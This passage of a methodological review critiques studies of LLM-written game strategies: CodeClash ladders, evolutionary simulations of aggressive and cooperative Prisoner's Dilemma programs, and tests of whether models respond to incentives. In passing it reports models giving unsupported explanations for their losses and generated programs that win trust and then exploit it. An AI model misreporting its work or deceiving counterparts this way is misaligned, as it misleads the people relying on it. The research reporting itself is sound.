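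The bootstrap also keeps the prompt, the eight models and the code-editing software the same. The researchers tested the effect of the software on the ladders with three models. Switching to software with more tools changed no score by more than two ranks. They had less evidence on the prompt, and argued that it was too short and general to favour any model.

A rating based on matches always depends on the other entrants. *PerfArena* (2026) avoids this by measuring how well models' code performs on a fixed set of tasks. Such a score is easier to compare over time, but a model may have memorised solutions to the tasks, and the method can't measure how a program responds to an opponent.

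### How the models edited their code

The ratings don't show how a model won, so Yang and colleagues also studied how the models edited their code. The three strongest models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically changed more than 400 lines per round and used 23 of its 30 commands. GPT-5 edited five or six files in about 15 commands, and o3 changed only 51 lines in about two files. None of these habits correlated with winning.

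Files accumulated as the tournaments went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 per tournament and never used 18 of them again in later rounds. o3 created fewer than five per tournament.

The researchers had GPT-5 check whether anything a model had seen could justify its edits. It found nothing to justify them in more than 65% of rounds for every model except the two Claudes, and in almost 80% for o3. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported explanations for its losses in 17% of rounds, and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. GPT-5's judgements agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the question.

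In another experiment, three models could read their opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5 did so in only 13% of rounds, but its share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the code in almost every round, and its share fell by 1.8 points. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so these changes may be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that models struggle to recover from defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a loss is more likely in a tournament that is going badly. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds in 70% of its tournaments and 15% of rounds in the rest. It wins 71% overall but only 25% after a loss, even though its chances never change within a tournament. The opponent is also revising, so a model could improve after a loss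 and still keep losing if its opponent improved equally.

*Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) uses the recorded tournaments to train a smaller model. Future leaderboards should identify models trained this way, because they have learned from these games and opponents.

### Publishing the ranking

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of pairings, with the number of matches, wins, draws and points for each pair. Readers can then calculate any of the ratings above, or leave out agents they consider duplicates. Results for each game should appear separately before any overall average.

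The researcher should then test every group of three agents for cycles. Eight agents form 56 such groups, so at the usual 5% level about three will test positive by chance. Simulating tournaments from the fitted ratings shows how many false positives to expect. With only ten tournaments per pair, as in a single CodeClash arena, the test can detect only strong cycles. If a cycle persists in new matches, the researcher should report it as a cycle rather than rank its members.

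To estimate the ranking's uncertainty, the researcher resamples the tournament data at several levels. Each resample draws programs from each generator, then opponents, then matches between them, and the researcher fits the ranking again. Revisions of the same program should stay together. If the claim covers games beyond those in the tournament, the researcher must resample games too. Opponents can stay fixed if the claim concerns only those opponents. A thousand resamples are usually enough to give each agent a range of plausible ranks.

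Agents should share a tier unless one finishes ahead of the other in at least 97.5% of resamples, which corresponds to the usual 5% test. Applying this standard to CodeClash's published error estimates gives four tiers. The first contains Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o3, the second Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini, the third only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the fourth Grok Code Fast and Qwen3 Coder. These tiers apply only to the six arenas. The gap between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, is no longer statistically significant when the arenas are treated as a sample from a larger set.

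## Simulating how populations of generated strategies change

A ranking is based on a fixed set of opponents, but people who see which programs do well may switch to them, which changes the opponents every program faces. In the first campaign tournament, for example, the agent that always attacks won mainly by exploiting the agent that always stays clean, and it would lose most of its points if people stopped using the clean agent. Some researchers therefore let successful strategies multiply in a simulation and see which strategies the population ends up playing.

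### Two models of a changing population

The Moran process, which comes from genetics, follows a population of fixed size one replacement at a time. Willis and colleagues used it in 2025 with 12 players:

1. Every player plays a match against every other player and adds up its points.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its points. A player with 6,000 of the population's 60,000 points has a 10% chance.
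3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, with equal chances for all.
4. These steps repeat until all the players are of one type.

A type that dies out can't return. If all types earn the same, each takes over with a probability equal to its starting share, so a type with four of the 12 players has a 33% chance. A type has an advantage only if it takes over more often than its starting share predicts. α-Rank uses a similar idea to rank strategies.

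The replicator equation is simpler because it ignores chance and treats the population as infinitely large. If *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i* and *A* is the table of average payoffs between types, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ[(*Ax*)ᵢ − *x*ᵀ*Ax*].

Here (*Ax*)ᵢ is what type *i* earns on average in the current population, and *x*ᵀ*Ax* is the average over the whole population. A type's share grows when it earns more than that average. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* prints this formula without the square brackets. Code based on that version needs them restored, because without them the shares stop adding up to 1.

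With two types, the equation comes down to four payoffs. Suppose aggressive players earn *a* against each other and *b* against cooperative ones, while cooperative players earn *c* against aggressive ones and *d* against each other. If *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*, each type does better when it is common, and aggression spreads only if its share starts above

*x*\* = (*d* − *b*)/((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

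If *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*, cooperation earns more regardless of how common it is, so it spreads whenever the initial population includes some cooperative players.

### Strategies with three attitudes from two models

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each to write 25 strategies for every combination of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and three prompt styles, 450 in all. The Default prompt described the game in game-theory terms. Refine began the same way, then had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. Prose presented the game as one of four stories, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and the model later converted its plan for the story into a strategy for the game. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics sharing their findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

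GPT-4o coded all the strategies, and people repaired or replaced the faulty programs. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the noisy version, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Each player in the Moran process represented an attitude, and for every match it used a program chosen at random from the 25 with that attitude.

The researchers checked whether the programs matched their attitudes, using the Default prompt without noise. GPT-4o's aggressive programs cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds, depending on the opponent, and Claude's in 15% to 21%. GPT-4o's cooperative programs cooperated in 37% of rounds against aggressive programs and in almost every round against the others. The aggressive prompt therefore worked, but neutral programs behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones, and both mostly played something close to tit-for-tat. A "balanced" population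 of four players per attitude therefore starts with eight players that reciprocate and four aggressive ones.

Willis and colleagues also entered strategies generated for each attitude in a tournament with 11 standard programs written by people, including tit-for-tat and a random player, and repeated it 200 times. For both models, the cooperative and neutral strategies did well and the aggressive ones did badly, although GPT-4o's aggressive strategies improved markedly with Refine. The researchers note that aggression might do better against other opponents.

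They then ran the Moran process 100 times for each condition. The table shows how often the whole population became aggressive.

| Model and prompt | Start: 4 of 12 aggressive | Start: 8 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, with noise | 8 of 12, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 14% | 66% | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 49% | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 13% | 35% | 23% | 60% |
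| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 4% | 36% | 15% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16% | 50% | 37% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 14% | 41% | 17% | 61% |
| Expected by chance alone | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

Aggression did worse than chance in almost every condition and never did clearly better. Each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

Noise made aggressive outcomes more common in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that with noise, a deliberate defection can look like an accident, so opponents are less sure they should retaliate. A simpler explanation is that noise reduces the differences in payoff, so chance decides more of the outcomes. In noisy matches between Claude's Refine strategies, every attitude earned between 1.95 and 2.24 points per round against every other, and the shares of aggressive outcomes, 37% and 60%, are about what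 chance would produce. The increase is therefore weak evidence that aggression works better with noise.

### How the prompt changes the threshold

The published payoffs, which are GPT-4o's average points per round without noise, show why the prompts led to different results. The thresholds below are new calculations that apply the replicator equation to those payoffs and leave out the neutral attitude. The paper does not report them.

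| Prompt | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative | When aggression spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.81 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 | Above 78% |
| Refine | 2.20 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.99 | Never |
| Prose | 1.65 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.82 | Never |

With the Default prompt, *a* − *c* is 0.26 and *d* − *b* is 0.91, so the threshold is 0.91/1.17, or 78%. In a mostly aggressive population, an aggressive player would earn less by switching to cooperation. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) therefore warn in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* that aggression could sustain itself. With the Prose prompt, cooperation earns 0.43 more against aggressive opponents and 0.53 more against cooperative ones, so it spreads from any starting mix. The model, the game and the three attitudes are the same in both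 cases, so a researcher's conclusion about whether a population of GPT-4o strategies can get stuck in conflict would depend on which prompt they used.

Claude's payoffs give a threshold of 91% with the Default prompt and none with the other two.

The 78% threshold is imprecise because it depends on a gap of 0.26 points between two average payoffs, each from a single set of 25 strategies per attitude. If the gap were half as large in another set from the same prompt, the threshold would rise to 88%, and if there were no gap, there would be no threshold. Willis and colleagues published no error estimate for these payoffs.

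They also worry that Refine is dangerous because it makes aggressive strategies more effective. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies did earn more with Refine, but mainly because they cooperated more. When the population started with eight aggressive players, aggressive strategies took over less often with Refine than with Default (49% against 66%). The results for Claude support the worry more, since Refine raised the share of aggressive outcomes from both starting populations.

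### Results with newer models

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and ran each Moran process 500 times. From a balanced start without noise, the most common outcome was cooperation for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral for the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Default prompt became aggressive in 2% of runs, close to its predecessor's 4%.

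By the same calculation, only three of the 12 combinations for these models have a threshold, all with Gemini models: 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with Prose, 98% for the same model with Refine, and 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Prose. With GPT-4o, Prose removed the threshold that Default had produced, but with both Gemini models it created one where Default had none. No prompt style is therefore a neutral way to measure a model's tendency to cooperate, and an effect found with one model may reverse with another.

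Noise mostly moved Zúñiga Bolívar's results toward chance, as in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception. With Prose and noise, its populations became aggressive in 40% of runs from a balanced start and 77% from an aggressive majority. The chance levels are 33% and 67%, so its aggressive strategies had an advantage there.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's provider predicts the outcome better than its generation does, but the evidence for a difference between providers is weaker than the significance tests suggest. All 500 runs used the same 75 strategies for each model and prompt, so more runs would not show how the model's other possible strategies would perform, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges. Each provider's model also coded its own strategies, whereas GPT-4o had coded all of them in 2025. Differences in coding could therefore account for part of the gap between providers and part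 of any change from the older models.

### Copying in proportion to payoff

In the Moran process, a player's chance of being copied is proportional to its total points, so adding the same amount to every payoff can change the result. Giving every player an extra 10 points per round, whatever it did, would not change anyone's incentives or the replicator equation's prediction. But it would turn payoffs of 2.8 and 2.3 into 12.8 and 12.3, making the chances of being copied almost equal. With GPT-4o's Prose payoffs, again without the neutral attitude, aggression's chance of taking over from a start of eight of 12 players would rise from 41% to 62%, close to the 67% expected if payoffs had no effect on copying.

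In their 2026 study of AI assistants that share a resource, Willis and colleagues used a rule that avoids this problem. Each user compares payoffs with one other user, picked at random, and copies that user's choice of model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the difference counts. The parameter β sets how strongly users respond to it. At the study's main setting of β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a peer who is 0.2 ahead 55% of the time, so much of the copying is close to random.

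The results depended heavily on β, and nobody knows which value describes real users. In a public goods game with groups of four, users with the cooperative attitude, which this study calls "collective", made up 53% of the final population at β = 0.25, 40% at β = 1 and 18% at β = 4.

### Small populations and large groups

With GPT-4o's Default payoffs, the replicator equation predicts that a population with two-thirds aggressive players becomes fully cooperative, because 67% is below the threshold of 78%. But 66% of the simulated populations that started with this mix became aggressive. The results differ because the simulated populations had only 12 players. Players don't play against themselves, which in a group this small lowers the threshold to 8.3 players (69%). The simulations started with eight aggressive players, so close to the threshold that chance determined most of the outcomes.

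The next table compares the two predictions with the published results for this starting population. The middle column shows the exact probability for a Moran process with eight aggressive and four cooperative players, calculated from the published payoffs.

| GPT-4o prompt | Replicator prediction | Calculated chance that 12 players become aggressive | Published simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Cooperation wins | 58% | 66% |
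| Refine | Cooperation wins | 49% | 49% |
| Prose | Cooperation wins | 41% | 35% |

All three calculated values agree with the simulations to within sampling error, so the four average payoffs are enough to explain the main result. The same payoffs can be used to calculate results for other population sizes. With Default payoffs and the same two-thirds start, aggression would take over in about 20% of populations of 120 players and in fewer than 1% of populations of 1,200. A result from 12 players is therefore a poor guide to a market with thousands of users.

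The number of players in each match also matters, and larger groups cooperate less. The 2026 study simulated 512 users playing in groups of either four or 64. It used programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini with either a collective or a selfish attitude. In the table, welfare ranges from 0% for the worst total payoff possible in the game to 100% for the best.

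| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributions are doubled and shared equally | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk: half the group must contribute to avert a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool: heavy use destroys a resource that can regrow | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

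In the public goods game, someone who contributes one point gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others cooperated, so they can't punish a particular free-rider. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the copying rule or the population size might explain the apparent conflict between these poor outcomes and the cooperative ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference between the games is at least as likely an explanation. Tit-for-tat works in a two-player match because retaliation affects only the player who defected, but in a group of 64 it affects everyone.

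### Fixed attitudes

In both Willis studies, users copy an attitude and then draw a program at random from that attitude's set. This suits cases where people share their instructions to an assistant but not the resulting code. It also prevents selection from favoring the best program within a set. Suppose one of GPT-4o's 25 aggressive strategies scored 3.20 points against cooperative opponents and the other 24 averaged 2.04. The attitude would still average the published 2.09 and appear unsuccessful. If users could copy the program itself, the one scoring 3.20 could spread, because it would outscore cooperative programs, which get 3.00 from each other.

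An attitude's name can also poorly describe what its programs do. In the common pool game with groups of four, raising β from 1 to 4 cut the share of collective users from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish strategies, which manage the resource well in small groups.

The 2026 study tested its labels by using four different words to ask for each attitude. "Altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial" produced similar strategies in all three games. But in the common pool game, when asked for "collective" strategies, all three models wrote ones closer to the selfish set than to those they wrote for the other three words.

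### When the model can write new strategies

A Moran process changes only the proportions of the strategies present at the start. Even the mutation in the 2026 study switches a user to another of the six existing combinations of model and attitude. In reality, a user whose program is losing could ask a model to write a better one.

In the checkers experiment from *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025), an LLM wrote each new program to beat the Nash equilibrium mix of the existing ones. Each of 20 runs began with three programs and added five. The original three then had about a quarter of the weight in the equilibrium, compared with the 3/8 they would have had if all eight programs were equally good. The newer programs were therefore better against this population, but the experiment included no outside opponents.

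In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a population of generated programs against outsiders. Over 20 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs to play 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors, and the final equilibrium mix of these programs then played 43 programs written by people. When an evolutionary search improved each new program before it joined, the mix's worst average loss to any outsider was 25 points, compared with 67 without the search. But its average winnings were also lower, at 51 points instead of 130. Weak programs had dropped out of the equilibrium, so the search did not favor programs that could exploit them. A population that keeps improving against itself can therefore become harder to beat but earn less against ordinary opponents.

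New code can also introduce behaviour that no initial strategy had, which a simulation restricted to the original programs would miss. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, five models revised their programs against a "hall of fame" of earlier ones. Some of the resulting programs cooperated and outperformed standard reciprocal ones, while others won the opponent's trust and then exploited it.

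In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the model Kimi-K2 rewrote its program between rounds after reading its opponent's previous code. Its Prisoner's Dilemma programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The researchers also applied the replicator equation to three types of agent, which aimed to maximise their score cooperatively, deceptively or by any means. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the agents free to use any means took over from every starting mix.

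These results depend on how the researchers request new programs. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) picks at random from five rewriting prompts, one of which asks for a completely different algorithm and another only for adjusted constants. Using just one of them could produce far more or far less variety. Repeated rewriting may also fail to add variety. *Mutation Without Variation* tests this by having models revise programs without any selection. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues trained each new program against all the earlier ones, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. This could be because the game rewards one style of play, or because the model tends to write similar programs regardless of what the game rewards.

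### Sensitivity checks

The most useful check is to draw 25 strategies per attitude at random from the original 25, with repeats, and recalculate the payoffs and the threshold. This needs no new matches, because every strategy has already played every other. Repeating the draw a thousand times shows how often the threshold exists and how widely it varies, which running the Moran process more times can't show. The researcher should then repeat the whole calculation for several prompts, including some that use synonyms for each attitude, and have one model code all the strategies in at least one version.

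Two starting mixes are too few. With 12 players and two types, only 11 starting mixes include both types, and the researcher can calculate the exact result for each. Repeating the calculation for 120 and 1,200 players shows how much of the outcome is due to chance. Every published percentage should appear beside the value expected if all types earned the same.

The researcher should test at least two copying rules, one based on total payoffs and one on payoff differences, and vary the strength of selection over a wide range. If aggression wins under only one rule, the finding applies only to that rule. The researcher should also test letting users copy individual programs instead of attitudes, and report how often the final population cooperates and what it earns, as well as which label won.

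Finally, the researcher should add newcomers to the finished population one at a time. The newcomers should include always defect, tit-for-tat and several programs that a model has written to beat that population. A newcomer with no advantage takes over a population of 12 once in 12 attempts on average. If one of the new programs takes over much more often, the population was stable only because nobody had yet written that program.

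## From winning programs to claims about strategic behaviour

Suppose a model writes tit-for-tat, and the program wins a well-run tournament and then takes over a simulated population. The model may have worked out from the payoffs that reciprocity would score well. Or it may have remembered that tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments, or taken the word "cooperate" as a hint. The program and its score are the same in all these cases. The cases differ in how the model would behave if the payoffs, wording or opponents changed, so a tournament that changes none of these can't show which explanation is right.

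### Recall of famous strategies

Prompts often make a famous game easy to recognise. In their rock-paper-scissors prompt, Hennes and colleagues name the game and tell the model to act as a "game theory enthusiast". Leaving out the name may do little to disguise the Prisoner's Dilemma, because payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 identify it almost as clearly.

Recalling a known strategy is harmless if the aim is a good program for a standard game. It is a problem for claims about a model's behaviour, because most real conflicts have no textbook answer, and a model that reproduces one for the Prisoner's Dilemma may behave differently elsewhere. Even without recall, winning code is weak evidence of reasoning. In CodeClash, most models won matches with edits that nothing in the match logs supported.

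The easiest way to make a game harder for a model to recognise is to change the labels. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) replaced the usual names of the moves in rock-paper-scissors and kept the payoffs. Willis and colleagues' Prose prompt disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma as stories, but only until the model had to turn its plan into a strategy for the game. A model may still recognise a relabelled game by its structure. Aguilar Martín avoided this by using a 5×5 board game, chosen partly because checks showed that the models couldn't recall how its pieces move.

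### Five models and a game without its usual words

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) combined neutral wording with changes in the incentives. In their prompt, they called the moves L and R and never mentioned cooperation or a dilemma. They described the payoffs in sentences, reported both players' previous moves and asked for a single letter. They asked each model 50 times for its first move and 50 times for its reply to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The answers give five probabilities of cooperating, which define a strategy that depends only on the previous round.

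This method is halfway between writing a program and playing live. The model considers one situation at a time, as it would in a match, but the situations are hypothetical. The researchers therefore get a complete strategy that they can analyse or enter in a tournament.

Four of the five models always cooperated on the first move, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. They differed mainly in how they played after a defection. Claude Sonnet 4 played a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the opponent defected. GPT-4o played grim trigger. Gemini played a noisy version of win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it after earning 0 or 1. GPT-5 played somewhere between that strategy and Forgiver. Llama 3.3 70B played a generous tit-for-tat that cooperated after about a quarter of the opponent's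 defections.

Pal and colleagues then tested whether each strategy belonged to any of three classes. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. A partner is a Nash equilibrium that always cooperates with a copy of itself. A rival never earns less than any opponent it plays. The simplest example of a rival is always defect.

In a game that never ends, all five strategies were partners. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only those of GPT-4o and Llama were still equilibria. For Claude, this failure is much smaller than it sounds. An opponent that always defects against Forgiver earns 5, then 1, then 5 again, because Forgiver retaliates once and returns to cooperation. In an endless game this averages 3 points per round, exactly what steady cooperation pays. If each round is followed by another with probability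 δ, the defector's expected total is

(5 + δ)/(1 − δ²),

while two cooperating players get 3/(1 − δ) each. At δ = 0.99, the defector gets 301 points instead of 300. Forgiver therefore fails the test by one point in 300, and a label of "equilibrium" or "not an equilibrium" hides how little is at stake.

The researchers also asked the models to respond to the last two rounds instead of only the last one. Fewer publications cover such strategies, so recalling published ones should help less. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced partner strategies, while those of Gemini and Llama fell into none of the three classes. This is only modest evidence against recall, since a model can answer questions about two rounds with a famous strategy that uses only the last one. Claude did use the extra round, defecting after mutual cooperation if the opponent had exploited it the round before.

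### What counts as responding to incentives

The more informative experiments varied the rules of the game. In one series, the prompt gave a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% probability that the interaction would end after each round. In another, each player earned 10 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating against a defector, 10 + *x* for defecting against a cooperator, and *x* for mutual defection. Raising *x* from 0 to 10 makes cooperation steadily less attractive.

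| Model | As the game becomes more likely to stop | As *x* rises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver throughout | Forgiver until *x* = 10, then tit-for-tat |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperates less at the start and after mutual cooperation | Moves from win-stay, lose-shift to a suspicious grim trigger |
| GPT-4o | Between grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, with no steady trend | Moves from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger |
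| GPT-5 | Cooperates less after exploiting the opponent and after mutual defection | Moves from Forgiver almost to always defect |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grim trigger throughout | Cooperates less after mutual defection, but unevenly |

Claude and Llama both ignored the stopping probability, but only Claude should have changed its strategy. At a stopping probability of 50%, always defecting against Claude's strategy, Forgiver, earns an expected 7.3 points, while cooperating earns only 6. Llama's strategy, grim trigger, is an equilibrium at all four probabilities tested. Gemini and GPT-5 changed their strategies in the direction theory predicts, but those strategies weren't equilibria at any of them. Judging the models only by whether their answers change would therefore underrate Llama and overrate Gemini and GPT-5.

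Llama also seems to have reacted to the mention of a stopping probability rather than to its value. It played generous tit-for-tat when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", switched to grim trigger when the prompt gave a 1% chance of stopping, and kept that strategy as the chance rose to 50%.

The payoff series allows a sharper test because it is easy to calculate when Forgiver stops working. Against Forgiver, an opponent that always defects gets 10 + *x* and *x* in alternate rounds. Its average of 5 + *x* exceeds the 10 points from cooperation when *x* is above 5. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in a long game for any *x* below 10. GPT-4o therefore responded sensibly when it switched to grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift, which has the same weakness as Forgiver. Claude kept Forgiver even when *x* was well above 5.

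Changes in wording also had large effects. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting always or almost always. The sentence adds no incentive, since the original prompt already said that the reward was the total number of points. Claude changed its strategy completely in response, although it made no change when the stopping probability made its strategy a bad one.

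A model responds to incentives if its strategy changes when a new payoff or stopping probability makes the old strategy a poor choice, and stays the same when only the wording changes. None of the five models met this standard consistently, though none is newer than GPT-5 and current models may do better. Such findings can also become outdated quickly. Pal and colleagues point out that in earlier work by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 defected in every round once it knew of any stopping probability, but GPT-4o did not.

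The study also shows that a ranking can reveal little about this. Pal and colleagues entered the five strategies in 15 round robins, one for each variant of the game with a neutral prompt. Claude won 12 of them, or 11 when they excluded matches between a strategy and its copy. Claude was the model that responded least to the game's parameters, but it had the best record because the other four strategies were mostly cooperative and its own, Forgiver, does well against such opponents.

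### Written strategies and live moves

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros let the models choose every move. Each main tournament began with two copies each of ten classical strategies and two models, for a total of 24 agents. After every phase of matches, successful agents multiplied and unsuccessful ones disappeared. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

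| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

At 75%, the match is too likely to end for even the threat of permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation, so Gemini's fall in cooperation to 2% fits the theory well. Gemini went from two agents to 16 by the last phase, while GPT-4o Mini, which cooperated more when it should have cooperated less, was extinct by the third. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the models met different opponents as the populations changed. That could explain the small drop from 85% to 77%, but probably not the gap between 2% and 96%.

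They argue that memorisation can't explain such results, because the literature contains no answer for matches with uncertain endings against other language models and random opponents. This shows that a model couldn't have memorised which agent would win, but it could still have memorised the advice to defect when a game will probably end soon, which is in many textbooks. The prompts used the standard payoffs and asked for C or D, and one of GPT-4o Mini's explanations mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma by name.

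The models also explained every move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning affected the models' choices. In a sample from the 25% tournament, Gemini cooperated in 63% of moves when its explanation mentioned how long the match might last and in 82% when it didn't. The correlation is suggestive, but situations that make defection attractive may also make the model more likely to mention the match's length. Editing the explanation before the model chooses its move would be a better test.

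Strategic fingerprints are the frequencies with which a model cooperates after each outcome of the previous round. Pal and colleagues object that these aren't strategies, because the models received up to 20 earlier moves as input. A model that cooperates after a first defection but not after a fifth would have a different fingerprint against a different set of opponents, even though its strategy hadn't changed.

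No published study seems to have compared one model's programs with its own live moves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is unclear whether a model that cooperates in live play also writes cooperative programs. There is better evidence about skill. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete programs for 16 one-player games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.673 when Flash played live and 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Flash could revise its programs for up to 256 rounds with feedback on its score, so practice explains some of the gain. Aguilar Martín found that a planner using model-written rules also played tic-tac-toe and Connect Four better than the model itself.

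*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can write a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when carrying out the steps itself. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a related gap in three families of open models. They used the models' internal activity to decode their beliefs about hidden parts of a game. Acting optimally on those beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. A good program can therefore come from a model that plays badly, and a low score in live play doesn't show that the model misunderstood the game.

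Pal and colleagues provide the closest comparison for cooperation, because their models also played ten-round matches live. When the prompt said "at least ten rounds", every model cooperated throughout, as its answers to the hypothetical questions had suggested. When it said exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and no model defected earlier. Because the players kept cooperating, the matches tested only the first move and the reply to mutual cooperation, not the situations in which the models' strategies differ. They don't show whether Claude would forgive a defection or GPT-4o would retaliate forever in a real match.

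### What the same question has shown about people

Economists have long compared people's planned and live choices. In the strategy method, participants say in advance what they would do in every possible situation, and the experimenter then plays out their instructions. In the direct-response method, they decide as the game unfolds. The usual worry is that someone planning calmly may underestimate how they will react to an actual betrayal.

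Studies mostly find that the strategies people write match how they play live. According to the literature summarised in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), the strategies that people write for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma resemble those that researchers infer from their live choices. A survey by Brandts and Charness found that in most experiments people behaved similarly whether they specified their choices in advance (the strategy method) or made them live. It found no treatment effect that appeared only under the strategy method. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) also found no significant difference in cooperation between the two methods.

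How players are asked for their choices can still matter. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studied games in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot. In the full version of the strategy method, players state a choice for every possible turn. In the reduced version, they state only the turn at which they would stop. Games ended significantly later with the reduced version than with live play, while the full version made no significant difference.

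A model's short prose plan is closer to the reduced version, since it summarises many situations in a few rules, while Pal and colleagues' separate questions are closer to the full one. Results from people aren't enough to establish how models behave, because a model's mistakes in live play come more from losing track of the game than from anger or temptation. But they suggest which formats to compare: a prose plan turned into code, a separate answer for every situation, and live play.

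### When a written strategy is the right thing to study

Sometimes the program is itself the behaviour being studied. Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service with limited capacity. Decisions come too fast for users to approve each one, so each user approves a general policy and the assistant carries it out. A tournament of written policies models this situation fairly directly, and more realistically than live play would.

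Written strategies can be replayed exactly and read as code, and they also make it easier to compare models fairly. When Willis and colleagues tested their public goods strategies on every possible history, Gemini's "collective" programs cooperated in 39% of cases, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. Because all the programs were tested on the same histories, this gap can't come from differences in opponents, a common problem in live tournaments.

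Willis and colleagues therefore present their results as signs of possible risks and of differences between models, not as precise predictions of what deployed assistants will do. A tournament can show that a certain mix of policies leads to the collapse of a shared resource, but estimating how often users would choose that mix requires data on users.

### Programs that read each other

In an open-source game, each program receives its opponent's source code before it moves. This can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 points each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1 point, so neither player gains by switching. Game theorists call such a pair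 a program equilibrium.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can understand strategic code. They gave models 239 programs from the Axelrod library and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right for 87.6% of the original programs, 88.0% with comments and class names removed, and 84.2% with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

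The small drop suggests that the models didn't depend on names like "TitForTat". It doesn't fully rule out recall, because the library is public and the code's structure was unchanged. The task is also narrower than understanding a strategy. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate get the same label because both cooperate with a cooperator, but a player deciding whether to defect needs to know which one it faces.

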